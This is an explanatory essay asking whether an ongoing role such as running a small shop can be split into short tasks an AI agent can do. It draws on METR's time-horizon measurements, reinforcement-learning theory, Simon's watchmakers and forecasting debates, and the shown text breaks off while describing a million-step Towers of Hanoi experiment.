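# Is an ongoing job for an AI agent just a chain of short tasks?

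## What does a time horizon measure, and how does a role differ from a task?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, combined with software that lets it do things like open files, run code, send messages and place orders. Since 2025, a common way to rate agents has been by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long those tasks take a skilled person. This rating is called the time horizon and comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI systems. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

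Much of the work that people would like to give to agents is never complete. A shop or a customer account, for example, needs someone to look after it month after month. A *bounded task* is a self-contained piece of work with a stated goal, a definite end and a way to tell success from failure. An *ongoing role* is work with no built-in end, which people judge by how things go over months. METR takes its measurements on bounded tasks, and how far they apply to roles depends a good deal on its method.

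### How METR arrives at the number

METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes people to complete. Its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes a suite of over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, gives them broadly the same instructions and tools as the agents, and asks them to work quickly. According to a review on the blog emptysqua.re, it paid them extra for speed or success and stopped them after eight hours. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours, rather than the ordinary average of two and a half. METR uses estimates for tasks without reliable timings.

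Then come the agents. METR puts each model into a *harness*, the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its text and decides when it runs, and sets it to work on every task six times. To the successes and failures METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that starts near certainty for very short tasks and slides towards zero for very long ones. With *t* for the time a task takes a human, the curve can take this form:

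p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

The fit estimates two numbers, *h* and *b*. The formula gives one half at t = h, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The other number, *b*, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve equals 0.8.

These two readings can differ widely. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic that METR measured in December 2025, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%. Fitting the formula to both values gives a *b* of about 0.58, a shallow slope, and extending that curve to 99% gives a horizon of about seven seconds. The seven seconds shouldn't be taken literally, since METR declines to report a 99% value because measuring one would require many more tasks, but it illustrates how much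 the horizon depends on the choice of 50%. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Marcus argues roughly that 50% is a low bar for anyone who needs the work done reliably.

An agent's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon doesn't mean a 50% chance on every task. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A shop owner would care whether an agent makes occasional mistakes or gets the same chore wrong every time.

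### Where the frontier stands

When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best agents had a horizon of under an hour. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reported that the figure had doubled about every seven months for six years. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours, but METR's confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66, as Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, as Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reported, and METR warned alongside the result that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite.

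To find where a curve crosses one half, METR needs tasks on both sides of the crossing, and it was running out of tasks that the agent fails. In January, METR (2026) had raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but in its progress report for February, METR (2026) already described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presented new evaluations of public models on 20 November 2026. It adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a human about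 a work week, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months. The work-week figure is round and second-hand, so it may be imprecise, but the 16-hour warning applied to the older suite, and it seems safe to put the frontier well past one working day for tasks of this kind. Models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports.

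Figures from inside AI companies are also much lower. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a commentary of November 2026, the technology writer Naam estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site ixbt.com. Part of the gap comes from how METR counts time. Its testers are new to each task, and a specialist might do the same job up to ten times faster, so the job counts as longer on METR's scale than on the company's. But Naam finds that projections in METR's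 style are 33 times the internal figure for OpenAI and 41 times the one for Google, and the messiness of real work may explain some of the remaining difference. All these figures are still for bounded tasks, and OpenAI's researchers mostly decided themselves which pieces of work were worth giving to agents.

### Why the test tasks stand alone

METR keeps its tasks self-contained so that a program can score the result and so that someone new to the work can start from the written instructions, which the comparison between human and agent needs to be fair. The horizon therefore corresponds to what a new hire or freelancer with no history in the workplace could do. METR says that an agent with an eight-hour horizon cannot necessarily do eight hours of an experienced employee's ordinary work.

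*Against the METR graph*, Witkin's hostile but useful critique, quotes the original paper's list of differences between its test tasks and real work. The test tasks involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, few require economising on a scarce resource, and very few are what METR calls "punishing". A shopkeeper routinely deals with other agents, scarce resources and punishing tasks. Lee adds that tasks in real workplaces connect to other tasks, and that sometimes it isn't clear what task needs doing.

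Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, wrote a note for METR in January 2026 about what people misread in his work. He explains that a time horizon is the amount of serial human labour an agent can replace at a 50% success rate, not the length of time it can work independently. The agent usually finishes that labour much faster than a person would. He also warns that horizons differ between domains by orders of magnitude. METR found them 40 to 100 times lower for work that requires looking at a screen and clicking than for software tasks, which matters for any role that involves using supplier websites and booking systems. Nor can people necessarily delegate every task shorter than the horizon, since some are only worth automating at 98% success or better.

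Kwa then considers whether an AI with a three-year horizon could stand in for a person on a three-year project, with the usual feedback from a manager, or could do that person's job entirely on its own. He says there is "no right answer", because METR has no tasks in which an agent goes back and forth with a human. His point is that the definition of a time horizon does not determine which of these a three-year horizon would mean, so measuring a longer horizon would not settle it either.

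### Work that ends and work that goes on

Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards, have long distinguished episodic tasks from continuing ones. The distinction appears in the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, and *E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to sort tests of AI agents. An *episodic* task has a terminal state, a point at which it is over. A chess game is episodic, and so is a request to fix a fault in a program. A *continuing* task has no terminal state, so the agent keeps acting and its score keeps accumulating.

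Episodic and continuing tasks also need different measures of success. In an episodic task, one can add up the rewards to the last step, R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T. A continuing task has no last step T, and the sum may grow without limit, so theorists either weight later rewards less (R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1) or take the average reward per step. People judge managers in much the same way, by takings per month rather than by whether they have finished.

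What happens between episodes is less obvious and probably more relevant to shops. Each episodic task starts fresh, regardless of how the last one went, and METR's six runs at each task are independent in this way. A role is never reset, so each day starts with the *state* left by the day before. State is everything that past actions leave behind and that affects later ones, such as cash, stock, promises, records, reputation and knowledge.

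A role differs from a task because it is open-ended, however little time it takes each day. Running a kiosk for an hour a day is an ongoing role from the first morning, while writing a compiler is a bounded task even though it may take half a year. In practice the line is a little blurry. E-Commerce Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs online stores, does have an ending, since it stops after 365 days and scores the agent on its total assets at that moment. A real merchant who emptied the shelves in December to raise the closing balance would lose sales in January.

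### One day in a small shop

For all that, anyone who watches a shopkeeper at work will see short tasks. Here is an ordinary day in an imaginary shop that sells kitchenware, with rough guesses at the minutes each job would take someone who knows the place:

- read yesterday's sales figures (5)
- check the stock list and mark what is running low (10)
- reorder coffee filters from the usual supplier (5)
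- answer a supplier who wants to raise the price of pans (10)
- change the price of two slow sellers (5)
- tell a customer whether a kettle comes in red (3)
- approve a refund for a cracked mug (5)
- book the courier for the day's orders (10)
- chase a parcel that has not arrived (5)
- pay an invoice (5)
- agree next week's shifts with the part-time assistant (10)
- check the till against the record of sales (10)

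Together these jobs take 83 minutes, and none takes more than ten. Each has a goal and an end, and in most cases an outsider could tell whether the shopkeeper did it properly. Fan and colleagues divide a merchant's day similarly. Their simulated day has 600 minutes, and nearly every action the agent takes uses up some of that time. Checking the balance takes 10 minutes, sending a message to suppliers takes 30, and opening a new store takes 60.

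The list leaves out what connects the jobs. The refund may depend on a promise from last week, and the reply about the pans on the bank balance at nine o'clock. A human shopkeeper mostly remembers these things. A language model has a *context window*, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. In E-Commerce Bench this is 128,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A year of trading produces many times more text than that, so the harness keeps deleting the oldest part. To keep information, the agent has to save it in *memory notes*, which are stored outside the context window and which it can read back later. Fan and colleagues allow it twenty of these. When a session ends with work unfinished, or when someone else takes over, there also has to be a *handoff*, which passes the work to the next session, agent or person. For example, an evening assistant might leave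 a slip by the till about a kettle that a customer will collect on Thursday.

At twelve jobs a day, a year of shopkeeping comes to 4,380 jobs, and its length on METR's scale depends on whether those jobs are separate. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could share them out. Its example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes new faults that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. If the shop's jobs are separate like the maths problems, the year is a ten-minute task done many times, and current horizons far exceed ten minutes. If each job depends on earlier ones, as in debugging, the year is one year-long task, far beyond the work week that METR's latest measurements reach. The *decomposition argument* is the claim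 that an agent able to do the tasks can do the role, given memory and handoffs. It depends on the jobs in a role being separate enough, or on notes making them so.

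## Why think that a role is only a chain of short tasks?

Judged by their time horizons, current agents should find most of a shop's ten-minute jobs easy. Getting from there to an agent that runs the shop for a year takes several more steps, and people who find the decomposition argument obvious tend to skip some of them. In full, it goes like this:

1. Everything that someone does in an ongoing role belongs to some bounded task, such as answering a supplier or paying an invoice.
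2. Deciding what to do next, and finding out what one needs to know first, is also a bounded task, and a short one.
3. Whatever a task needs from the past fits into notes and handoffs that the agent can read when the task begins.
4. The agent does all these tasks, including the deciding and the note-writing, well enough to repair its mistakes faster than they pile up.
5. Therefore the agent can fill the role for as long as the role lasts.

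If the first four statements are true, it's hard to see what could still go wrong. Premise 4 allows for some mistakes, since human shopkeepers sometimes get a refund wrong and stay in business. Premise 2 is more demanding than it seems, because it has to cover *standing priorities*, the aims and duties that apply to every task in a role, such as staying solvent. An agent that writes excellent replies to customers while the cash runs out is choosing its tasks badly, even though it does them well.

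The short version of the argument has only premise 1 and the claim that the agent can do the tasks. It is invalid because an agent that can do each task can't necessarily do the whole job, just as someone who can play each bar of a sonata can't necessarily play the whole sonata.

### Where the argument comes from

Nearly two years before METR published its measure, the AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed calling a system a *t-AGI* if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time *t* (Ngo 2023, *Clarifying and predicting AGI*). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can do with their minds. A one-second AGI would have to beat most experts at trivia and recognising objects, a one-hour AGI at exams and most tasks in white-collar jobs, and a one-month AGI at founding a startup or supervising a large project.

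The ladder stops at one year, where the system would have to beat people at basically everything. Some projects, such as proving Fermat's last theorem, take people much longer, but Ngo argues that these "can almost always be decomposed" into subtasks that can be done without keeping the whole project in mind. He grants that keeping it in mind often helps humans.

This claim is more modest than the one about shops, because Ngo applies it only to projects of more than a year. He also ranks founding a startup far above the one-hour tasks that fill an office day, and thinks that staying coherent over time is very difficult, even for people. One commenter disputed the claim even for projects of more than a year, because learning higher mathematics from scratch or becoming a surgeon takes longer than that. Such training does look hard to split, because nobody can take over the third year from a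 student who did the first two.

A reader's comment on a forecast by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, comes closer to the case of the shop. The comment appears below Greenblatt (2025), *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*. The reader describes getting through long tasks by doing a series of small ones, and says that working out what to do next, and what to refresh one's memory about beforehand, also takes less than a day. The reader therefore expects that a team of agents, each good only at short tasks, will at some point become competent enough together to do much longer ones. This is premise 2 almost word for word.

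Ajeya Cotra of METR gives the most careful recent version of this argument in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026). She starts from how people divide software work. They can't usefully divide an hour of debugging line by line, because the right next action depends on everything before it. A day's work on a simple browser game divides a little better, though the parts keep interfering with each other. A month-long job divides quite well, and a team with several years of work should nearly always divide it. She suspects that many large projects are really "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat", meaning collections of shorter tasks that look like single large ones.

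If an extreme version of this is true, agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size. Manager agents would divide up the work, other agents would carry out the pieces, and all of them would keep records good enough that none had to understand the whole. Cotra adds that METR built its test tasks to resist this kind of splitting. A time horizon measured on such tasks may therefore understate what an agent can do on work that splits easily, which is a point in favour of the shop.

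She doesn't expect the scheme to work completely, because people do better when they have a feel for the larger project that no ticket in a tracking system captures. She writes that it might take two months to divide a six-month project cleanly enough for people without that feel to carry it out, which is a problem for the word "short" in premise 2. She still thinks the scheme could go surprisingly far in software. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* goes further and forecasts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026, but only for software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. Some shop work is like that, such as checking the till, but setting a price isn't, because its effect on sales may take months to show.

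### Shifts, resignations and manuals

Human organisations are probably the best everyday evidence for the argument. Their roles continue for decades while people come and go, and few businesses would survive a resignation if a role required one person to remember everything. A hospital ward looks after a patient around the clock with nurses who work in shifts, and supermarkets stay open after their managers leave. Much of what the next person needs is written down. Franchise chains, for example, open restaurants under people who have never run one and give them a thick manual.

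Agents might even have an advantage over people. Cotra points out that they are much cheaper and more patient, so they could do far more tracking and documenting than human teams do.

But staff rarely all leave on the same day. The nurse who takes over in the evening was on the ward last week, and a new shop manager can ask the shop assistant why the red kettles are under the counter. Even an employee who doesn't last long usually stays for some months. An agent whose context window no longer includes last week's events has its notes and the shop's records, and perhaps nobody to ask. Human turnover shows that no single person has to remember everything, but Premise 3 also requires the notes and handoffs to be enough by themselves.

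### Could a horizon become infinite?

Splitting won't help if running the shop for a year is really one long task. A related argument is that time horizons must at some point jump to infinity. If that is right, no task would be too long, and the year wouldn't need to be split.

Suppose an agent almost never fails at tasks that take a professional ten years. It would be strange if its horizon had to double four more times before it could do 160-year tasks, because it has presumably already learned whatever there is to learn about keeping a project on course.

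Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gave two reasons for this view in a conversation with Filan (2026) in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. First, he expects that an AI will one day beat the best humans at essentially every task. Its success rate would then be close to 100% at every task length, so the curve would never cross 50%. Second, he thinks that moving from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires learning many separate skills, while moving from 100-year to 500-year tasks mostly requires getting slightly better at what he calls long-horizon agency. This includes noticing mistakes, making plans and changing approach when stuck, which help at many points in many kinds of task. He admits that he has had trouble writing out this second reason in a formally sound way.

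The argument depends on how long a task must be before these general skills are enough for longer ones too. Greenblatt thinks the threshold for humans is around a few months. The skills people use for a task of several months also work for one of a few years, but the skills for a day or a week aren't enough for several months. He expects the threshold to be longer for AIs. If he's right, the argument offers little support for an agent that has only proved itself on ten-minute jobs. It applies to an agent that can already stay on course for months, which is what people doubt in the case of the shop.

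Another objection is that the word "infinite" assumes perfect reliability. An agent that succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks will get through ten in a row about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), and 69 in a row about half the time. Its horizon for such chains is therefore about 69 million years, which is enormous but finite. A shop owner wouldn't care about the difference, but a forecaster should, because an exponential trend can eventually reach any finite horizon without a jump.

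Another objection is that METR's task lengths leave out the people who failed. Filan describes tasks that only one person in 10,000 can do, in an hour, and that an AI completes 30% of the time. The AI is far better at these tasks than people are, yet its 50% horizon is below an hour. An AI could therefore outperform humans at every task length and still have a finite horizon. Human testers also had trouble with long tasks, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. They completed nearly all of the four-second tasks in METR's original study and about half of the one-hour ones, though many of the failures came from missing expertise or from giving up early to move on to better-paid tasks. Lifland prefers a definition under which the human always finishes eventually and the AI has to be at least as efficient, which would allow the horizon to become infinite.

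The objection most relevant to shops concerns why long tasks are hard. In one of METR's three-second questions, the agent picks the shell script out of four file names. In one of the eight-hour tasks, it writes specialised graphics-chip code to make a trading tool thirty times faster, which takes many more steps, and harder ones. If agents fail at long tasks because the steps are hard, better models may eventually manage tasks of every length. But if they fail because each step carries a small risk of a mistake they can't undo, their chance of success falls towards zero as the steps multiply, however capable they are.

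A task can take long because its steps are difficult or because it has many of them, and a horizon doesn't separate the two. A year of shopkeeping is long almost entirely because it has so many steps, few of them difficult. If difficulty is what stops agents, they should be able to run a shop soon, but if the number of steps stops them, a shop is close to the worst case.

### How much the AI Futures forecasts depend on the jump

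The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario from 2025 in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. The jump to infinity affects its forecasts a good deal, and the arithmetic is simple. Let the first doubling of the horizon take time *T*, and let each later doubling take a fraction *r* of the time of the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take

T + rT + r²T + … = T / (1 − r)

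If the first doubling takes four months and *r* = 0.9, the horizon reaches infinity after 40 months. With *r* = 0.99, it takes 400 months, or more than 33 years. With *r* = 1, growth is an ordinary exponential and the horizon never reaches infinity. The project measures doublings in effective compute (the computing power used for training, adjusted for better algorithms and data) rather than in months, but the result is just as sensitive to *r*.

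The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says the trend "should eventually shoot to infinity", though this depends on how one interprets horizons. When Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, replaced this assumption with a purely exponential trend in his own settings, the date at which AI can do all the coding at a leading AI company moved five years later, to 2034. In the older model behind *AI 2027*, removing the assumption moved a similar milestone from January 2027 to September 2028.

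Other modeling choices matter about as much. The project's newer model puts that older milestone in December 2031 even with faster-than-exponential growth, mainly because it assumes AI will speed up AI research less. If horizons keep doubling every four months, Kokotajlo gets 2030 without any jump.

There is little evidence for any particular *r*. Lifland now gives a 90% probability to growth faster than exponential, up from 45% in the original model. He told Filan that the curve's shape is very hard to set, and that he set it largely by judging how much harder one increase in task length is than another, with some weight on past data. Hilton, in *Jacob Hilton's Shortform*, considers it unreasonable to give more than about 5% weight to a faster-than-exponential fit to METR's 50% horizons.

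In August 2025, Greenblatt expected a doubling time of about 170 days. He gave a 10% to 15% chance that this effect would make doublings twice as fast before agents could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability, and he put Kokotajlo's figure at about 35%. The latest reported doubling time is 3.6 months, or about 110 days, which is faster than Greenblatt expected but not twice as fast. The speed-up may also have another cause. Kokotajlo leaned towards attributing an earlier speed-up to AI companies' sudden expansion of reinforcement learning, partly because scores on other benchmarks had sped up too.

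Splitting could itself cause a jump in time horizons. Cotra's colleague Tom Cunningham has suggested measuring a task by how long a large team would need for it, rather than by how long one person would. If long projects are bundles of shorter ones, extra length adds little difficulty once agents can do the pieces, so horizons measured in single-person hours should rise sharply. But a jump explained this way isn't independent evidence that long work splits.

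### One-second tasks and unanswered email

Epoch AI objected to the decomposition argument in 2025. If doing the pieces were enough, then an AI that could do every one-second task could automate the entire economy, since any larger task can in principle be divided into one-second tasks. Epoch AI calls this absurd because dividing a task makes each piece depend heavily on what happened in the others. It also makes credit assignment difficult, that is, working out which of many small actions led to a good or bad result.

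Email is the main example. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and by 2025 AI could produce a plausible one faster than any human. People were still writing their own. To find out why, the author went through emails received over the past year:

- For a message about a possible job, with an invitation to talk, the AI didn't know whether the author wanted the job or when the author was free.
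- For a follow-up to an earlier conversation about a project, it didn't know what the two people had discussed.
- For a request for feedback on someone's work, it lacked expertise in the specific topic.
- For advice to people interested in Epoch AI's kind of research, it knew little about what the work is like or how the organisation runs on the inside.

The difficulty was mostly that the AI lacked information or didn't know what the author wanted, and hardly ever the writing itself. Giving the AI access to a calendar is easy, but the rest might require regularly recording people's in-person conversations, which would raise privacy and security problems, and teaching it which opportunities a person cares about and how they like to write.

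The one-second objection seems to defeat the short version of the argument, but the full version can answer it because one-second tasks fail premise 3. Someone new to a program might need a ten-minute briefing to add one correct line, so the handoff would take hundreds of times as long as the work. Cotra says much the same about an hour of debugging. The disagreement is then over how long a piece of work must be before it is self-contained enough to hand over with little briefing. Cotra guesses around two working weeks for software. The shop argument works only if the answer for shop jobs is about ten minutes. That is a strong assumption, although shop jobs may depend on each other much less than lines of code do.

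The email example also only partly applies to shops. Epoch AI's imagined assistant is an outsider answering somebody else's mail. An agent that has run the shop since spring wrote the earlier messages to the pan supplier, and can look them up if it kept them. It would still lack whatever the supplier said to the shop assistant at the counter. Unless someone had told it, it also wouldn't know that the owner would rather lose money on pans than drop a supplier who helped her through a bad year.

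### Knowing which parts are needed

Under Greenblatt's post, another reader replied to the one who does long tasks as a series of small ones, pointing out that being able to do the parts of a task doesn't mean knowing what they are. The response in a further comment was that managers break projects into tasks for other people in relatively little time, so an AI that can do other tasks of that length should also be able to break up projects.

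That answer is reasonable, and it is why premise 2 is on the list. But it treats deciding what to do as one more skill, which someone has to test. METR's horizons provide little evidence about that skill, because whoever wrote the instructions has already decided what needs doing.

The twelve jobs in the kitchenware shop had the same advantage, because they came from an imaginary shopkeeper who knew the place. Some of them would reach an agent anyway, as a message from a customer or an invoice with a date on it. Others are on the list only because someone thought of them. No one writes in to report that two pans are selling slowly, or to ask why a regular customer has stopped coming. Each of these jobs takes a few minutes once it is on the list, but an agent could answer every message within a minute and still reach December without having ordered any Christmas stock.

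## When can a long job be split into short ones, and where has it worked?

The theory of when work can be split up successfully is older than AI agents. Much of it goes back to Herbert Simon, an AI pioneer and professor of administration at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. *The Architecture of Complexity* (Simon, 1962) explains the advantage of working in pieces with a story about two watchmakers.

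### Two watchmakers and a safe

Hora and Tempus each build watches of about 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, the watch falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora first builds units of ten parts that hold together by themselves. He joins ten of these into a larger unit and ten larger units into a watch, so when he answers the phone, he loses only the unit he is working on.

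Suppose that each time either man adds a part, there is a 1% chance that a call interrupts him. Tempus then finishes a watch without interruption with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or a little over 40 times in a million attempts. Hora has to finish 111 units per watch, but he finishes each one without interruption with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about nine times in ten. Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. According to a list of study questions from MIT, the computer scientist Nancy Lynch noticed that this calculation is off by a factor of two. Tempus needs about 2.3 million attempts to add a part for each finished watch and Hora needs about 1,170, so the ratio is close to 2,000.

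Hora does better because each unit he finishes stays together. If Tempus had only thought of his watch as a hundred groups of ten parts, it would still have fallen apart.

It also matters whether anyone can tell that a piece is finished. Simon describes a safe with ten dials of 100 settings each. Trying combinations blindly would take about 50 billion billion attempts on average. But if the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, a thief can set the dials one by one in about 500. The clicks provide a separate test of success for each dial. Without them, a thief who had nine dials right couldn't tell that from having none right. In a shop, checking the till has a similar test of success, but choosing which kettles to stock for the winter doesn't.

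### How much the pieces affect each other

Unlike the parts of a watch before assembly, the parts of a business usually have some influence on each other. Simon calls a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible. In the short run, each part behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends on them only "in an aggregate way".

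His example is a well-insulated building whose rooms have fairly good walls and are divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room even out in a few hours, while differences between rooms take days to even out. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures, because the heat a room receives from its neighbours no longer depends on which of their cubicles started warm.

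A shop looks fairly similar. A refund and a courier booking on the same morning hardly affect each other, but over a month both change the bank balance, which affects what the shop can order. Whoever places the order needs to know the balance but not the details of every refund, so a short record can sometimes replace a long history.

Simon admits that very few conceivable systems have this property, but he thinks it is common in nature and in organisations. In his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper, Paul Cilliers of the University of Stellenbosch calls this view "a little optimistic". He argues that the connections that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear, so their effects are difficult to predict in any general way. For example, one rude reply among hundreds usually does a shop no harm, but it might if the customer writes for the local paper.

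### Taking decisions one at a time

In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman worked out how to reduce a long series of decisions to single choices. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, gives his equation in this form:

V\*(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′|s,a) · [R(s′|s,a) + γV\*(s′)]

Here *s* is the present state, *a* is an action, and *s′* is a state that the action may lead to, with probability P. R is the immediate reward, and γ, as before, makes later rewards count for less. The sum is over all possible next states. V\*(s) is the highest expected total discounted reward from state *s* onwards.

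An agent that knew V\* for every state would only need to look one step ahead. For each action, it could add the immediate reward to the value of the next state, then take the action with the highest total. Together, these choices would make up the best possible long-term plan.

There are two catches. First, *s* has to include everything from the past that matters, even a promise that nobody wrote down, and Dietterich assumes that the agent can observe all of it. Second, someone has to know V\*, the function that accounts for the long-term consequences. The basic methods for computing it take far too long when there are many states. Even ignoring differences in cash, a shop with 200 products and between 0 and 50 of each in stock has 51²⁰⁰ possible combinations of stock levels, a number with 342 digits. In practice, people have to estimate how much better it is to be in one state than another.

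### Rent on Friday

A shop has $300 in the bank and must pay $300 in rent on Friday. It sells 30 cans of tomatoes a day at $1.50 each and has four days of sales before then. Its wholesaler offers 400 cans at $0.50 each or 100 cans at $0.70 each. The owner has told an agent to buy the cans at the lowest cost per can.

| | 400 cans at $0.50 | 100 cans at $0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the order | $200 | $70 |
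| Cash left after ordering | $100 | $230 |
| Cans sold by Friday | 120 | 100 |
| Takings | $180 | $150 |
| Cash on Friday | $280 | $380 |
| Cans left over | 280 | 0 |

The agent orders 400 cans, which is the right answer to the task it was given. On Friday the shop is $20 short of the rent, with 280 cans in the storeroom. With the small order, the shop could have paid the rent and had $80 left, though it would have run out of tomatoes on the fourth day.

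Scoring the agent by the shop's total assets, as E-Commerce Bench does with its simulated merchants, doesn't solve this. If the leftover cans are valued at their cost of $0.50 each, the bulk order leaves the shop with $420 in cash and stock, and the small order leaves it with $380. An agent maximising total assets would still buy 400 cans if it looked only at Friday's total.

Changing the value of cash does solve the problem. Suppose the owner tells the agent to count every dollar in the bank on Friday as $1.50. The bulk order is then worth 280 × 1.5 + 140 = $560, and the small order 380 × 1.5 = $570. The agent now chooses the small order without knowing about the rent, so buying tomatoes can again be split off as a five-minute job. Any value above $1.40 has the same effect.

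But someone had to work out the $1.50, and that takes different knowledge from buying tomatoes. They need to know when the rent is due, what sales are likely to be, and roughly what the shop's other agents are about to spend. The right figure also depends on the landlord. If he accepts late payment for a $20 fee, the bulk order is better after all, since $420 minus $20 is still more than $380. If he would end the lease, no discount on tomatoes is worth missing the rent. The figure also has to be updated once the rent is paid, because an agent that still counts a dollar as $1.50 will turn down bulk discounts that the shop should take.

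The manager has to find this value. The second premise of the decomposition argument requires that this be a short task, and it probably is for a bill with a date and an amount. It is less clear for a supplier's goodwill, which a shop can also run out of but which has no date or amount.

### Perfect pieces and a worse whole

Researchers in reinforcement learning ran into the same problem when they split up tasks to make learning faster. In Dietterich's method, MAXQ, a programmer divides a problem into subtasks, and these into smaller subtasks. Each has a rule for when it is over and a local reward for how it ended. The value of choosing a subtask is then a sum:

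Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V is the expected reward while subtask *a* runs, and C is the expected reward from the rest of the larger task *i* after *a* finishes. In the tomato example, V includes the bargain and C includes the rent.

Splitting a problem like this makes learning much faster, partly because each subtask can ignore most of the state. For example, a robot choosing a route usually doesn't need to know what it is carrying. But splitting also weakens the guarantee about the result. MAXQ's learning algorithm finds a *recursively optimal* solution, in which every subtask does the best it can by its own standard, given how its subtasks behave. This can be worse than a *hierarchically optimal* solution, which is the best overall result that the given division into subtasks allows and may require some subtasks to do worse by their own standard.

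*A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) illustrates the difference with the choice of an exit. Say a robot is 10 steps from the north door of a building and 15 from the south door. If its subtask is to get outside quickly, it goes north. But if its destination is 40 steps from the north door and 5 from the south door, it walks 50 steps in total instead of 20. The programmer can fix this by including the destination in the subtask's inputs.

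The other repair is to give each ending its own reward, as with the value of cash. Dietterich warns that the programmer then has to guess how desirable each ending is, which can be difficult, although a learning algorithm can improve the guesses. He also points out that the problem doesn't arise when a subtask can end in only one way. Paying an invoice is close to this, since the shop has either paid it or still has to. A negotiation about the price of pans can end in dozens of ways, and the best one depends on the rest of the business.

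### Four conditions

Taken together, these ideas suggest that a long job splits into short ones when four conditions hold:

1. A compact record of the present state contains everything from the past that the next piece needs.
2. Each piece has its own test of success, so that someone can tell whether it worked before going on.
3. The value of the whole follows from the value of the pieces, provided that each way a piece can end has the right price.
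4. Someone knows where the pieces begin and end.

The theory tends to take the fourth for granted, so it is easy to overlook. Hora designed his watch in units, and Dietterich leaves the programmer to divide the job into subtasks because MAXQ can't learn the division.

A job that fails one of these conditions can still get done, but then somebody has to keep track of the whole job, and the split no longer explains the success. All four conditions are matters of degree, so in practice what matters is how nearly a job meets them and how much effort it takes to make it fit. Two projects from 2025 and 2026 went far beyond what a single agent could do in one attempt, and both very nearly met all four.

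### A million moves without a mistake

The Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023 moves and twenty need 1,048,575. When researchers asked leading reasoning models to write out all the moves, the models did well with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero beyond that.

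In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with twenty disks without a wrong move. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and fairly cheap OpenAI model, and made a new request for each move instead of asking for all the moves at once. Each prompt contained the strategy, the position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, which went into the next prompt.

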